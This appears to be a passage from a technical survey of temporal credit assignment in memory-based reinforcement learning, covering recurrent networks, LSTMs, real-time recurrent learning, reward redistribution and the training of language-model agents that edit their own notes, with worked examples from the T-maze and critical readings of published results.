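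In a robot navigation task with 20 memory states, this version achieved an average reward of 2.26 per 100 steps, compared with 2.15 for the sampled one, and used half as many steps for each gradient estimate. But every update involved all the memory states, so this version took about 30 times as long to reach a reward of 2. A single run of Heaven/Hell took more than two days on a computer cluster.

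## Assigning credit through a recurrent network

A recurrent network goes further than Aberdeen and Baxter's controller and has no write actions at all. At every step it computes a new memory state from the old one and the latest input:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ; ψ)

Here the memory state h is a vector of numbers, x is the input and ψ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Because h changes smoothly with the weights, a learner can calculate how a small change to any weight would have changed a later error. It then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error.

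A network with a single number of memory is enough to show this in the forward-only T-maze. Let x be 1 for a left-pointing sign, −1 for a right-pointing one and 0 everywhere else. The memory follows hₜ = whₜ₋₁ + vxₜ, and at the junction the network outputs y = uh, where a positive y favours a left turn. The weight v sets how strongly the network writes the sign into memory, w how much it keeps at each step, and u how strongly the memory affects the turn. At the junction,

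y = u × wᴸ⁺¹ × v × x₀

where x₀ is the input from the sign. With L = 10, w = 0.9 and both u and v at 0.1, the output is only about 0.003. But its derivative with respect to v is about 0.03 in size, so the learner knows which way to change v after every run. An agent that stores the sign by coin flip gets useful experience on only 1 run in 2,048.

If u is 0, the derivative with respect to v is also 0. The same thing happens in a controller whose memory states are all alike. Small random starting weights avoid this exact zero.

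### Why the learning signal fades

The usual way to calculate these derivatives is backpropagation through time. The learner records a run, measures the error at the end and works backwards one step at a time. If E is an error at step T, its derivative with respect to an earlier memory state hₖ is

∂E/∂hₖ = ∂E/∂h_T × ∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ × … × ∂hₖ₊₁/∂hₖ

Every factor after the first measures how strongly one memory state depends on the one before. In the one-number network, each of these factors is w. If w is 0.9 and the sign was 100 steps ago, their product is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If w is 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and a small error produces a huge update. In larger networks the factors are matrices, but long products still tend to shrink or grow in the same way.

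Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, blamed this decay for most of the difficulty that recurrent networks had in learning to store information for long periods. Their LSTM network adds memory cells with a more direct connection from one step to the next. In its modern form, a cell's content c follows

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

where g is the new content on offer, i is the input gate and f is the forget gate. Both gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. An output gate controls when the rest of the network can read the cell.

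Each step back along the cell multiplies the derivative by f, the forget gate's value. At f = 1 the learning signal doesn't fade, and at f = 0.99 about 37% of it remains after 100 steps. The original LSTM had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing f at 1. Researchers added the gate later so the network could clear old contents.

In the T-maze, a trained LSTM could open its input gate at the sign, close it in the corridor and open its output gate at the junction, but it has to learn this timing. Before training, if the forget gate is at ½, the error signal halves at each step and shrinks to 1/2,048 over the 11 steps back to the sign.

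### Cutting the history

Backpropagation through time has to store every step it works back through, so learners usually use truncated backpropagation, which cuts their experience into segments and passes errors back only within each one. The memory state still carries over from one segment to the next.

If the cut falls between the sign and the junction, the network may still have the sign in memory when the agent turns. The learner can then improve how the network reads its memory, but it gets no direct signal about how the network should have stored the sign. The network might still learn indirectly to store it. For example, if it learns to preserve its memory over shorter gaps, the same weights may preserve it over longer ones.

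A segment longer than the gap can still separate the sign from the junction. Suppose segments last 20 steps, the cuts fall at random and the sign comes 11 steps before the junction. Both are in the same segment only if the junction is in one of the last nine positions, which happens 45% of the time. Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that only the last step in each segment gets a derivative that reaches back through the whole segment. Overlapping segments would fix this but need much more computation, so standard programs don't use them.

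### An LSTM in the T-maze

Bakker tested whether an LSTM with three memory cells and 12 ordinary hidden units could learn the T-maze from rewards. The network estimated a value for each action. Training used the temporal-difference error as the network's prediction error, and passed errors back indefinitely through the memory cells but only one step through the other units.

For comparison, Bakker replaced the LSTM with either an older recurrent network trained by backpropagation through time or a table of values and one writable memory bit. The rest of the learning system stayed the same. Corridor lengths ranged from 5 to 70, with ten runs for each.

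The LSTM succeeded on every run up to a corridor length of 50, and less often beyond that. The other two methods failed at much shorter lengths, and the writable bit did worst. Bakker suggests this was probably because the bit's learner never calculated how past events affected performance. The older network's learner did, but its derivatives shrank toward zero.

Even random observations in the corridor hardly affected the LSTM. In another task, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart whose controls were sometimes reversed. It could see the direction of the controls only for the first second. The LSTM learned to balance the pole indefinitely in two of ten runs, and for hundreds or thousands of steps in the other eight. The older network never learned to balance it beyond the first second.

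Exploration also mattered. Bakker trained a second network to predict where value errors would be large, and the agent explored more in those places. The agent therefore learned to walk steadily down the corridor while still trying both turns at the junction.

Bakker also used eligibility traces, but these can't explain the success at length 50. With γ = 0.98 and λ = 0.8, a trace shrinks to about 0.000005 of its original size over 50 steps. The error at the junction reached the stored sign through the memory cells.

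### What to store and what to do

An agent with a recurrent network assigns credit in two ways. Derivatives through the memory state teach it what to store, while returns and value estimates teach it which actions led to reward. Both appear in the policy gradient for a recurrent network, which adds up over all steps

(return from this step onward) × (gradient of the log-probability of the action, given hₜ)

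The return determines whether the action becomes more or less probable. The gradient runs back through hₜ to every earlier memory state, so the update also changes how the network stores information that influenced the action. *Recurrent policy gradients* (2010) used this method to let policy updates depend on any event in the history, and tested it on a T-maze with long delays.

In the passive T-maze, learning what to store is the main difficulty. In the active maze, the agent must also learn to step left and read the sign. Let p be the probability that it does so, k the probability that it still holds the sign's direction at the junction, and u now the probability that it follows its memory. The expected reward is

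½ + pku/2

Derivatives through the memory state can raise k and u, but not p. If the agent stepped right, it never saw the sign, so no change to its memory could have recovered the sign's direction. If it stepped left, the learner can use the derivatives to store the sign better, but not to work out whether stepping left was a good idea. It can't extend them back from the observation to the move that produced it, because it has no formula for how the maze turns moves into observations. The learner can raise p only by using the return that followed the step left.

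Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the difference with a pair of tasks in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*. In the passive task, the agent faces a coloured square for five seconds, collects apples for 30 seconds and then has to pick the matching colour from four. Their agent stored a summary of every moment and learned to retrieve the relevant ones. Because the reward came soon after the choice, it solved the task even with γ = 0.96, which makes a reward 100 steps away count for less than 2% of its full value.

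In the active version, the agent had to search two rooms to find the coloured square. When the apples gave large, variable rewards, the same agent wandered at random instead of searching. It had learned to remember the colour and choose correctly if it happened to see it, so its average score was slightly better than guessing. When the apples were worthless and γ was close to 1, it also learned to search, which suggests that the reward from the apples had masked the much smaller benefit of searching.

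### Carrying the derivatives forward

Real-time recurrent learning, which Williams and Zipser introduced in 1989, avoids both the stored history and the cut. Alongside the memory state, the learner keeps a table Sₜ showing how sensitive each number in memory is to each weight. It updates the table at every step:

Sₜ = JₜSₜ₋₁ + Iₜ

Jₜ is the derivative of the new memory state with respect to the old one, and Iₜ is the direct effect of the weights at this step. In the one-number network, the sensitivity to v follows sₜ = wsₜ₋₁ + xₜ. The sensitivity is 1 after a left-pointing sign and 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, at the junction 11 steps later. The learner multiplies this by the weight u and the output error, and can update v immediately.

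The signal still fades with this method, because the table contains the same products of derivatives that backpropagation computes. If w is 0.9, the sensitivity after 100 steps is about 0.00003.

Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. If all n memory units connect to each other, there are about n² weights and the table has about n³ entries. Updating it takes about n⁴ multiplications per step, or 100 million for a network of 100 units. In a diagonal network, each unit connects only to itself, so each weight affects just one unit and the computation is proportional to the number of weights. *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2023) applied the exact method to video games and 3D environments using diagonal networks. Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber cautioned in the paper that the amount of computation is again a problem in networks with several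 recurrent layers, where a weight in one layer affects the layers above.

Separating the units doesn't have to limit what they can store. Elelimy and colleagues explain that almost any linear recurrent network has an equivalent diagonal one, as long as the weights can be complex numbers. Multiplying by a complex number can rotate a pair of values as well as shrink them, whereas a real weight can only rescale a value or change its sign. Their recurrent trace units use this design. Adding an optional nonlinear step improved results, but the equivalence is then no longer exact.

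One experiment compared trace units with a GRU on a task where one signal predicts a later one, giving every learner the same amount of computation. The GRU was trained with truncated backpropagation, so using longer segments meant using a smaller network. The trace units predicted better at every setting, even when the GRU's segments were longer than the gap between the signals.

The forward method's speed advantage depends on how the agent learns. If the agent updates after every step, truncated backpropagation takes longer as the segments grow, while the forward method's time per step stays constant. If the agent processes large batches cut into separate segments, the two methods take about the same time.

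### One sample at a time

*Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (Farr, Reddi and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case, a streaming agent that learns from each step as it happens and then discards it. Backpropagation can therefore reach back only one step.

Farr and colleagues trained four agents on their main test, MemoryChain, with lengths from 2 to 128 steps and five runs each. MemoryChain is the one-bit recall task that Wang and colleagues gave to frozen networks. The first agent had no memory, the second had a GRU with one-step truncation, the third had trace units with one-step truncation, and the fourth had trace units with the exact forward method.

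All three agents without the forward method had returns near zero beyond 16 steps. The agent that used it had returns close to the maximum up to 48 steps, but lower returns at 64 steps. Two of the agents had identical trace units and differed only in how they calculated derivatives, so the improvement must come from the forward method.

Farr and colleagues describe MemoryChain as a test of credit assignment over time. By Ni and colleagues' definition, however, its credit assignment length is 1, because only the final answer affects the reward. The test shows that the network learned from the derivatives to store the bit, but not that the agent could credit an early action for a later reward.

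The agents also used eligibility traces to assign credit to early actions. The sensitivity table records how the weights affected the present memory state, and the eligibility trace accumulates the resulting gradients so that later errors can update earlier predictions. The two can be combined without changing either.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. Farr and colleagues tested two streaming algorithms on five memory tasks. At least one of the algorithms solved each task, but neither solved all five. The researchers also compared one of the algorithms with ordinary PPO on eight robot-control tasks with hidden positions or velocities. It beat PPO on one task, matched it on one, did worse on five and failed to learn the other.

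The forward method is exact only if the weights stay fixed. In practice they change at every step, but the table still contains sensitivities calculated with older weights. Farr and colleagues proved that the error is at most proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the largest share of its contents that the memory keeps per step. Raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this bound about 110-fold, so the error can be largest for long memories. A correction for recent weight changes reduced the error and appeared to speed up learning when the agent had to recall a bit from 16 steps earlier.

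### Does the recurrent part need training?

The GRU with one-step truncation failed beyond 16 steps, yet the GRU of Wang and colleagues held a bit for 128 steps with its recurrent weights frozen. Wang and colleagues also trained for 10 million steps instead of 500,000, and learned from large batches. One-step updates may have disturbed a memory that worked well enough at first. The streaming result therefore shows that exact derivatives help an agent that learns one sample at a time, but not that a network must train its recurrent weights to remember a bit.

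Freezing those weights doesn't remove the learning signal either. Wang and colleagues blocked changes to the recurrent unit but let derivatives pass through it, so the layer that feeds the memory could still learn what to send. In tasks with images, the network that processes them could learn too. Small trainable layers called mixers followed each recurrent unit. Freezing reduced the number of trainable weights in these networks by 47% to 70%.

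The experiment tested a GRU and a linear recurrent unit (LRU), which is a diagonal network with complex weights. The overall averages were close, but some tasks gave a different answer:

| Task | GRU trained | GRU frozen | LRU trained | LRU frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole without sensing velocity, hard | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Report the first item seen, medium | 0.66 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.18 |
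| Catch a ball in a cup, velocities only | 970 | 677 | 972 | 967 |
| Make a cheetah run, positions only | 900 | 680 | 838 | 770 |
| Battleship from images | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Freezing hurt the GRU more than the LRU in most of these tasks. On the ball and cup task, the frozen GRU averaged 677 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 467. Seven normal runs and three scores of zero would produce those figures, so the frozen network probably worked in most runs and failed completely in a few.

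The LRU did better on Battleship when frozen, but this is weak evidence that training does harm, because there were only five runs and the trained version's scores varied widely. In the image tasks, the frozen networks also started with a learning rate six times that of the trained ones.

A frozen LRU keeps a fading, rotating trace of everything it receives, much like the memory traces of Eberhard and colleagues. Freezing the mixers as well lowered the average score on 18 tasks from 0.464 to 0.392 for the LRU and from 0.386 to 0.341 for the GRU, so learning to use the trace mattered. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which frozen networks failed at counting tasks.

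### Attention and value transport

Attention gives the learning signal a shorter route to old events. A network with attention keeps a separate record mₖ of each past step and reads a weighted average of them, Σₖ aₖmₖ. If the weights are held fixed, the derivative of this average with respect to mₖ is aₖ, however long ago step k was. An untrained network that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 steps gives each a weight of 0.001, whereas a signal that is multiplied by 0.9 at every step shrinks to about 10⁻⁴⁶ of its original size over the same span.

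This direct route helps the agent learn what to retrieve, but it doesn't reward the action that obtained the information, as the active tasks showed. The remedy that Hung and colleagues proposed in 2018, Temporal Value Transport, used the agent's retrievals to assign that credit:

1. The agent retrieves old records while estimating the value of its present situation.
2. If the retrieval is strong enough, the learner takes the value estimate for the next step.
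3. It adds a share of this estimate to the reward at each past step, in proportion to the attention on that step. It skips recent steps, which ordinary learning can already reach.

Suppose the agent in the active T-maze expects a reward of 1 as it nears the junction, with 80% of its attention on the moment it read the sign. If the method transports 90% of the value, the learner adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 to the reward at that moment, so stepping left to read the sign now seems to earn a reward almost immediately.

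With this addition, the agent learned to search for the coloured square, even with large rewards from apples in between. It also learned to pick up a key that would open a door much later. The agent retrieved its memory of the key to predict its reward, which was enough for the method to credit picking up the key. It didn't need that memory to choose its actions, because walking to the door was right with or without the key.

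Hung and colleagues called the method a heuristic. It adds the transported value as an extra reward that doesn't come from the environment. After training, the agent's value estimates for the search phase were higher than its actual returns. If the agent retrieves an irrelevant memory, the method can also reward the wrong actions. On a set of ordinary tasks, the agent usually did as well with the method as without it, but the method made it slightly worse on one.

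### Redistributing the reward

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) objected that value transport doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. They instead move the existing reward to earlier steps without changing the total. An LSTM reads the episode and, after each step, predicts the final return. The change in that prediction becomes the step's reward.

For example, suppose an agent in the active T-maze steps left half the time and always turns correctly if it has read the sign. Its average reward is 0.75. A perfect predictor would redistribute the reward as follows:

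| Event | Predicted return | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| The episode starts | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The agent steps left | 1 | +0.25 |
| It steps right instead | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| After stepping right, it guesses correctly | 1 | +0.5 |
| After stepping right, it guesses wrongly | 0 | −0.5 |

The rewards along each route still add up to the 1 or 0 the agent earned, so redistribution preserves the best policies, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved. With an ideal redistribution, no action changes the expected sum of later rewards, so the agent can judge each action by its immediate reward.

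Redistribution makes the credit for stepping left arrive earlier, but it can't increase that credit. If the agent rarely stores or uses the sign, reading it barely changes the expected return, so the predictor has little to redistribute. The predictor must also learn to remember the relevant event. Even then, it may not credit the event if a later observation reveals the outcome. For example, if the agent can see a key in its hand at the door, the predictor may rely on that and give no credit for picking the key up.

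In experiments, the method learned much faster than standard ones on small tasks with delayed rewards. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, especially those where rewards came late.

Later work has kept the idea but often replaced the LSTM. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes later methods that either fit a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the return, or spread the return evenly across the steps. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends redistribution to teams, where the learner must also divide credit among agents. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), the learner moves reward to events that help explain the outcome, again without changing the total.

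*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The most popular training method for these models gives every part of the reasoning the same credit for the final answer. *RREDCoT* divides the reasoning into segments and uses the language model to estimate how much each segment raised the chance of a correct answer. This avoids training a separate LSTM, but the estimates can be misleading if a problem has several very different solutions. Because the model's input includes all its earlier text, the method addresses credit assignment but not hidden states.

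Fewer later methods build directly on value transport than on the others, although the problem it addressed remains open. Strauss and colleagues' proposal for crediting observations has a similar aim but uses a minimum value for the action to avoid giving extra reward.

### Teaching memory with extra predictions

Reward may be too rare to teach a network what to store. A learner can add an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that the network must make from the same memory state. If the network has to report the sign's direction at every corridor square, it gets an error as soon as it forgets the direction, so it can learn to remember the direction before it learns to turn correctly. The auxiliary task therefore raises k in the formula ½ + pku/2 even if u has not yet increased.

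The agent of Hung and colleagues had to reconstruct its current image, last action and last reward from the summary it stored. This helped it store useful details without a signal from the distant reward. A version without the reconstruction task did worse on the passive colour-matching task.

In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents to describe the hidden state in words. The agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid but sees only a 5 × 5 area. Objects can change when they touch, and nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. It gets a reward only if it reaches the goal within 243 steps.

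The extra prediction is a short text with blanks. It gives the agent's position and direction, the goal, the next subgoal, what the agent is carrying and whether its last action made progress. A program fills in the correct answers, mostly from the simulator's hidden state. The agent never sees these answers as input, and it doesn't need the text to act after training.

Nasir and colleagues compared this with ordinary PPO on 60 tasks, with ten runs each. The tasks were in four groups of 15:

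| What the agent has to do | Result with the extra prediction |
|---|---|
| Reach or hold an object already on the grid | both methods succeeded |
| Make an object, then reach or hold it | better on all 15 tasks |
| Make an object and put it beside another | better on 6, neither succeeded on the rest |
| Line up objects along the way to make something | neither succeeded |

The agents with the extra prediction learned from information that the PPO agents never received, including the hidden goal. But knowing the goal doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In detailed tests on two of the tasks, agents did well when they predicted only their position and the effect of their last action, but badly when they predicted only the goal and subgoal.

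The method suits simulators, where the correct answers are available during training, but a robot in an unfamiliar building would not have those answers. The choice of prediction also matters, since Kar and colleagues found that training memory to predict observations and rewards worked less well than training it directly for reward.

An auxiliary task also doesn't ensure that the agent has the experiences it needs. Nasir and colleagues attribute the failures in the hardest group partly to the lack of a reward for lining objects up. The extra prediction could train the network to track that subgoal, but it didn't reward the agent for achieving it.

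## Language-model agents that edit their own memory

An agent built on a language model can keep its memory in plain sentences, which it writes, edits and later reads back. It needs this memory because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The usual design adds every reply and tool result to the text the model reads at the next step, so the text keeps growing. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-repair set-up where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task. Even when the text fits, long inputs take a lot of computation, and models tend to miss details in the middle of them (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *MemPO*).

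Many agents therefore write notes or summaries and drop the transcript. From then on, the agent acts on its notes and its latest input. If two different conversations produce the same notes, the agent can't tell them apart, so it has created perceptual aliasing by shortening its own record.

### A POMDP made of text

The parts of a POMDP correspond to such an agent roughly as follows:

| Part of the POMDP | In a language-model agent |
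|---|---|
| State | databases, files, web pages and users' circumstances, mostly out of view |
| Observation | the latest message or tool result |
| Action | a complete reply or tool call |
| Memory state | the notes or summary |
| Memory write | adding, changing or deleting a note |
| Reward | usually a score for the final answer |

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, write one step as

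z = Read(M, o), then a ~ π(a | o, z), then M′ = Update(M, o, o′)

Here M is the stored memory, o the current observation, z what the agent retrieves, a its action and o′ the next observation. The Read step is new. A large store doesn't fit in the context window either, so the agent sees only the entries that a search returns. The search can therefore miss a stored fact that the agent needs.

A text note can also take far more forms than a bit or a slot. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token note has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms. A learner can't estimate a separate value for each, so it has to rely on the model to generalize across similar notes.

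A language model differs from the T-maze agent mainly in that it can already read its memory. In the T-maze, the expected reward was ½ + ku/2, so an agent that ignored its memory gained nothing by storing the sign. A language model that finds "the user now lives in Bristol" in its notes can use the fact without being trained to do so, so u starts high and better notes bring more reward from the beginning. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Memory-R2*. They trained only the part of the system that writes the memory, then gave the memory to a model that had not been trained to answer from it. That model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, rose from 26.4 to 45.2 out of 100.

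### One score for every edit

*Memory-R1* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to this problem. One agent learns to manage an external store of notes, and another learns to pick out the useful ones and answer questions. With only 152 training examples, the system got the best results at the time on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations over many sessions. The answering agent gained more from training when it worked with a better memory manager, as expected from the product ku.

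MEM1, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in the same year, has no separate memory store. The model updates a summary as part of its reasoning and sees only the previous step. In both systems, the reward comes from the final answer, with no separate reward for memory quality.

Such systems often train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the learner compares the scores. Attempt i gets an advantage of

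Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The learner makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if Aᵢ is negative. This method doesn't need a value function, but it gives every memory edit in an attempt the same credit.

Suppose an assistant edits its notes once in each of 25 turns. At turn 5, the user mentions moving to Bristol. At turn 12, the assistant tidies its notes. At turn 25, the user asks which local office to visit, and the assistant can answer only if its notes mention the move. Four attempts might go like this:

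| Attempt | Turn 5 | Turn 12 | Score | Credit for every edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stores the move | keeps it | 1 | +1 |
| B | stores the move | deletes it | 0 | −1 |
| C | stores nothing | keeps all its notes | 0 | −1 |
| D | stores the move | keeps it | 1 | +1 |

Attempt B stored the right fact at turn 5 but gets the same blame as attempt C, which didn't store it. The other 23 edits in each attempt get credit or blame for an answer they didn't affect.

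Averaging still favours storing the move, but it takes many attempts. If a note raised the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 70%, which is a more realistic case, it would take about 46 attempts with the note and 46 without for the difference to reach two standard errors. Even if the other 24 edits were all irrelevant, about one of them would appear to help or hurt that much by chance.

### Comparing attempts with different memories

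At turn 12, attempts A and C both keep all their notes, but A gets +1 and C gets −1. C was already bound to fail because its notes never mentioned Bristol. Yan and colleagues call such comparisons unfair. Earlier edits have become part of the agent's environment, so attempts that began with the same task are no longer in the same situation.

They describe the resulting credit as noisy or biased, but noise is probably the larger problem. The scores of the other attempts don't depend on what this attempt does at turn 12, so subtracting their average doesn't change the direction of the update on average. But the update still varies with luck in earlier turns. If half the attempts reach turn 12 with the fact in memory, those that keep their notes score ½ on average and those that delete the fact score 0. If every attempt started turn 12 with the fact, those that kept their notes would always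 score 1 and those that deleted it would always score 0.

Memory-R2 creates comparisons of this second kind. One model plays two roles, extracting facts from the conversation and deciding whether to insert, update or delete notes. Training works as follows:

1. The model goes through the whole conversation several times, and the learner saves its memory before each session.
2. A fixed model answers questions from the final memory. Each session gets credit for the questions whose evidence came from that session.
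3. The learner picks some sessions at random. For each one, it restores a saved memory and has the model repeat that session several times.
4. It tests each repeat immediately on the questions about that session and compares the repeats only with one another.

The repeats start from the same memory, but they also get their reward sooner and depend on labels that show where the evidence for each question is. Any improvement could come from the fairer comparison, the shorter delay or the extra information.

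The scoring can also attribute a mistaken deletion to the wrong session. If each turn in the Bristol example is a session and the model deletes the fact in session 12, the scoring attributes the error to session 5, because the question about Bristol still belongs to that session. Repeating session 12 doesn't reveal the mistake, because the immediate test covers only what the user said in session 12. Such deletions must have been uncommon, since the trained system's final memory lacked only 6.7% of the evidence it needed.

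On LoCoMo, Memory-R2 scored an F1 of 50.6, compared with 43.1 for Memory-R1 and 26.6 for MEM1. All three used the same 7-billion-parameter base model, but the Memory-R1 figure comes from the Memory-R1 paper rather than a new run.

### Scoring the memory itself

The agent in *MemPO* searches for information over many steps. At each step it writes a summary, reasons and calls a tool, and it then keeps only the latest step. Each summary gets the usual credit for the final answer plus credit based on

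P(correct answer | summary) − P(correct answer | all earlier steps)

Both are probabilities that the model itself assigns to the correct answer, given the question. Their difference is zero when the summary is as useful as the full record, a condition that resembles the definition of a sufficient memory.

In the Bristol example, suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 given the full record. If the summary at turn 12 omits Bristol, the probability might fall to 0.3, for a reward of −0.6 at that step. But later summaries would get the same penalty, because the full record still mentions Bristol even after the agent can no longer see that mention.

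The measure also gives credit only for information that makes the answer more probable. A list of searches that found nothing could keep the agent from repeating them, but it might not raise that probability.

Li and colleagues trained the agent on tasks with one or two questions and tested it with up to ten at once. The table shows F1 scores when the agents searched a local copy of Wikipedia. The agent in the middle column kept the full transcript instead of a summary, and trained with ordinary GRPO:

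| Questions per task | MEM1 | Full transcript | MemPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.7 | 54.6 | 56.5 |
| 6 | 18.8 | 29.8 | 34.3 |
| 10 | 19.6 | 11.0 | 24.2 |

With two questions, keeping the full transcript worked almost as well as MemPO, but with ten it worked worse than MEM1's summaries. It also used nearly four times as many tokens as MemPO on average. MemPO may have outperformed MEM1 partly because it first learned from about 10,000 successful runs by GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

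Li and colleagues also trained the same summarising agent with ordinary GRPO, so that the extra memory reward was the only difference, and the version with the reward did better. On ten-question tasks, its summaries made the correct answer more probable over the first ten steps, while the other version's summaries made it less probable. This result suggests that training worked as intended, but it is weak evidence of better memory because the reward targets this same probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that summaries from different steps and attempts start from different situations, so their comparisons may still be biased.

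### Dividing credit among agents

Some systems divide the work among several agents. In *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a builder turns a conversation into facts, a summariser condenses them, and a third agent retrieves what it needs and answers. If the answer is wrong, any of the three may have caused the error. Finding which one did is mainly a problem of structural rather than temporal credit assignment, because only a few steps separate the builder's first note from the answer.

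Their method, TreeMem, tries several continuations of each agent's work. The builder produces several sets of facts, the summariser produces several summaries of each set, and the third agent answers several times from each summary. An agent's output gets the average score of all the answers that depend on it. For example, if a set of facts that includes Bristol leads to two summaries and four answers, three of them correct, the builder gets 0.75. (The builder also gets a penalty for long notes, although the printed formula adds this term instead of subtracting it.)

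The averaging reduces the effect of luck in later steps, but not in earlier ones. For the update, the learner picks one path from each set of facts and compares their summaries. A good summary can therefore rank below a poor one because it was based on worse facts. Memory-R2's repeats avoid this unfair comparison.

On PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test about simulated users whose preferences change, TreeMem averaged 72% across conversations of 32,000, 128,000 and a million tokens. Memory-R1 averaged 59% and MEM1 58%.

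### Different users, different notes

In *Personalized Memory Rubrics*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the standard for good notes vary between users. For example, deleting an old preference may be right for someone who often changes their mind but wrong for someone who rarely does. A language model compares successful and failed attempts and writes a checklist covering completeness, timeliness, consistency, conciseness and relevance. Part of the checklist applies to everyone, and part is specific to one user.

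The checklist affects training but not the finished agent. A frozen copy of the model reads it and calculates how probable each token in the agent's notes would be. If the checklist makes a token more probable, that token can get extra credit:

new credit = A × [1 + λgm(w − 1)]

Here A is the ordinary GRPO credit, and the weight w measures how far the checklist favours the token. The switch g is 1 if the checklist's preference agrees with the outcome and 0 otherwise, and m is higher for new wording than for text copied from old notes. The adjustment applies only to successful attempts, since it is harder to tell which edit caused a failure. With λ = 0.5 and w at most 1.28, a token's credit can rise by at most 14%.

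The user-specific part seems to help modestly. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6.5 points in all six test settings. Users with stable preferences benefited more than those whose preferences changed often. For frequent users whose preferences changed often, the personal checklist lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, possibly because their habits changed before the method had enough evidence to learn them.

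### Storing doubts as well as facts

The methods described so far teach an agent which facts to write down. Liao and colleagues address facts that may be wrong. If a web service times out several times, an agent might note that the service has failed. It then avoids the service, so it never finds out that the problem was temporary.

Their system, BeliefMem, stores several explanations with a score for each, such as "the service has failed" and "the service is limiting requests". Keeping the second explanation in view gives the agent a reason to try again. When new evidence of strength Δ supports an explanation, its score p becomes

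p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

If p and Δ are both 0.7, the score rises to 0.91, and another observation of the same strength raises it to 0.973.

This is only loosely a belief state. The scores for competing explanations don't have to add up to 1. Three timeouts from the same outage count as three pieces of evidence, although they may provide little more information than one. Evidence for a rival explanation cuts an existing score to 0.25, however much evidence supported it before. Bayes' rule would account for all of this. A language model also estimates the strength of each piece of evidence, and Liao and colleagues say the scores are not calibrated probabilities.

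In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, BeliefMem succeeded 59.9% of the time with half of the available stored experience. The best competing memory system succeeded 54.0% of the time, and an agent with no memory succeeded 22.4% of the time. When the researchers planted false conclusions in BeliefMem's memory, it corrected nearly twice as many as a version that stored single facts.

The benefit of storing uncertainty itself is harder to measure. On LoCoMo, replacing the scored explanations with single facts cut F1 from 42.4 to 22.6. But Mem0, an existing system that stores single facts, had a published score of 41.0, so the single-fact version was weak for a system of its kind. BeliefMem also follows fixed rules instead of learning from reward which doubts to record.

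### How much comes from better credit?

The best evidence on credit assignment comes from training the same system twice, once with the same credit for every edit and once with more precise credit. Comparisons between two complete systems also reflect differences in prompts, training data and memory design. The table shows four same-system comparisons. The last is from Selvakumar (2026), *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, where an agent that operates simulated apps gets extra credit, based on similar past turns, for tool calls that change something.

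| Experiment | Test and measure | Same credit | More precise credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | LoCoMo, F1 | 46.6 | 49.7 |
| Mao and colleagues | PersonaMem (128,000 tokens), % correct | 64 | 75 |
| Han and colleagues | PersonaMem (32,000 tokens), % correct | 62.2 | 76.8 |
| Selvakumar | AppWorld, % of tasks completed | 35.4 | 45.8 |

More precise credit did better in every comparison, so the gains don't come only from a stronger base model or a better prompt. Extra computation is harder to rule out, because Memory-R2's repeats give the learner additional samples and TreeMem generates many more answers for each set of facts. Mao and colleagues found that the extra branches added little time per training step and that training needed fewer steps, but also that scores rose with the number of branches before levelling off. A fairer comparison would use ordinary credit with the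 same total number of answers.

In Memory-R2, the training schedule mattered much more than the credit rule. Yan and colleagues trained first on conversations of up to 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. When they started with 32, the final F1 was only 24.1. The agent learned from the long conversations at first, reaching about 47 on validation questions, but then its performance collapsed. Early mistakes in its notes carried over into every later session.

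The result from Han and colleagues is surprisingly large for a method that changes credit by at most 14%. Judging by the published percentages, the systems don't seem to have all answered the same questions. The best competing system's 67.47% matches 112 correct answers out of 166, while Han and colleagues' 76.76% matches 142 out of 185 and isn't possible with 166 questions. The 62.16% for ordinary credit also matches a total of 185, so the table's comparison with ordinary credit may be sound.

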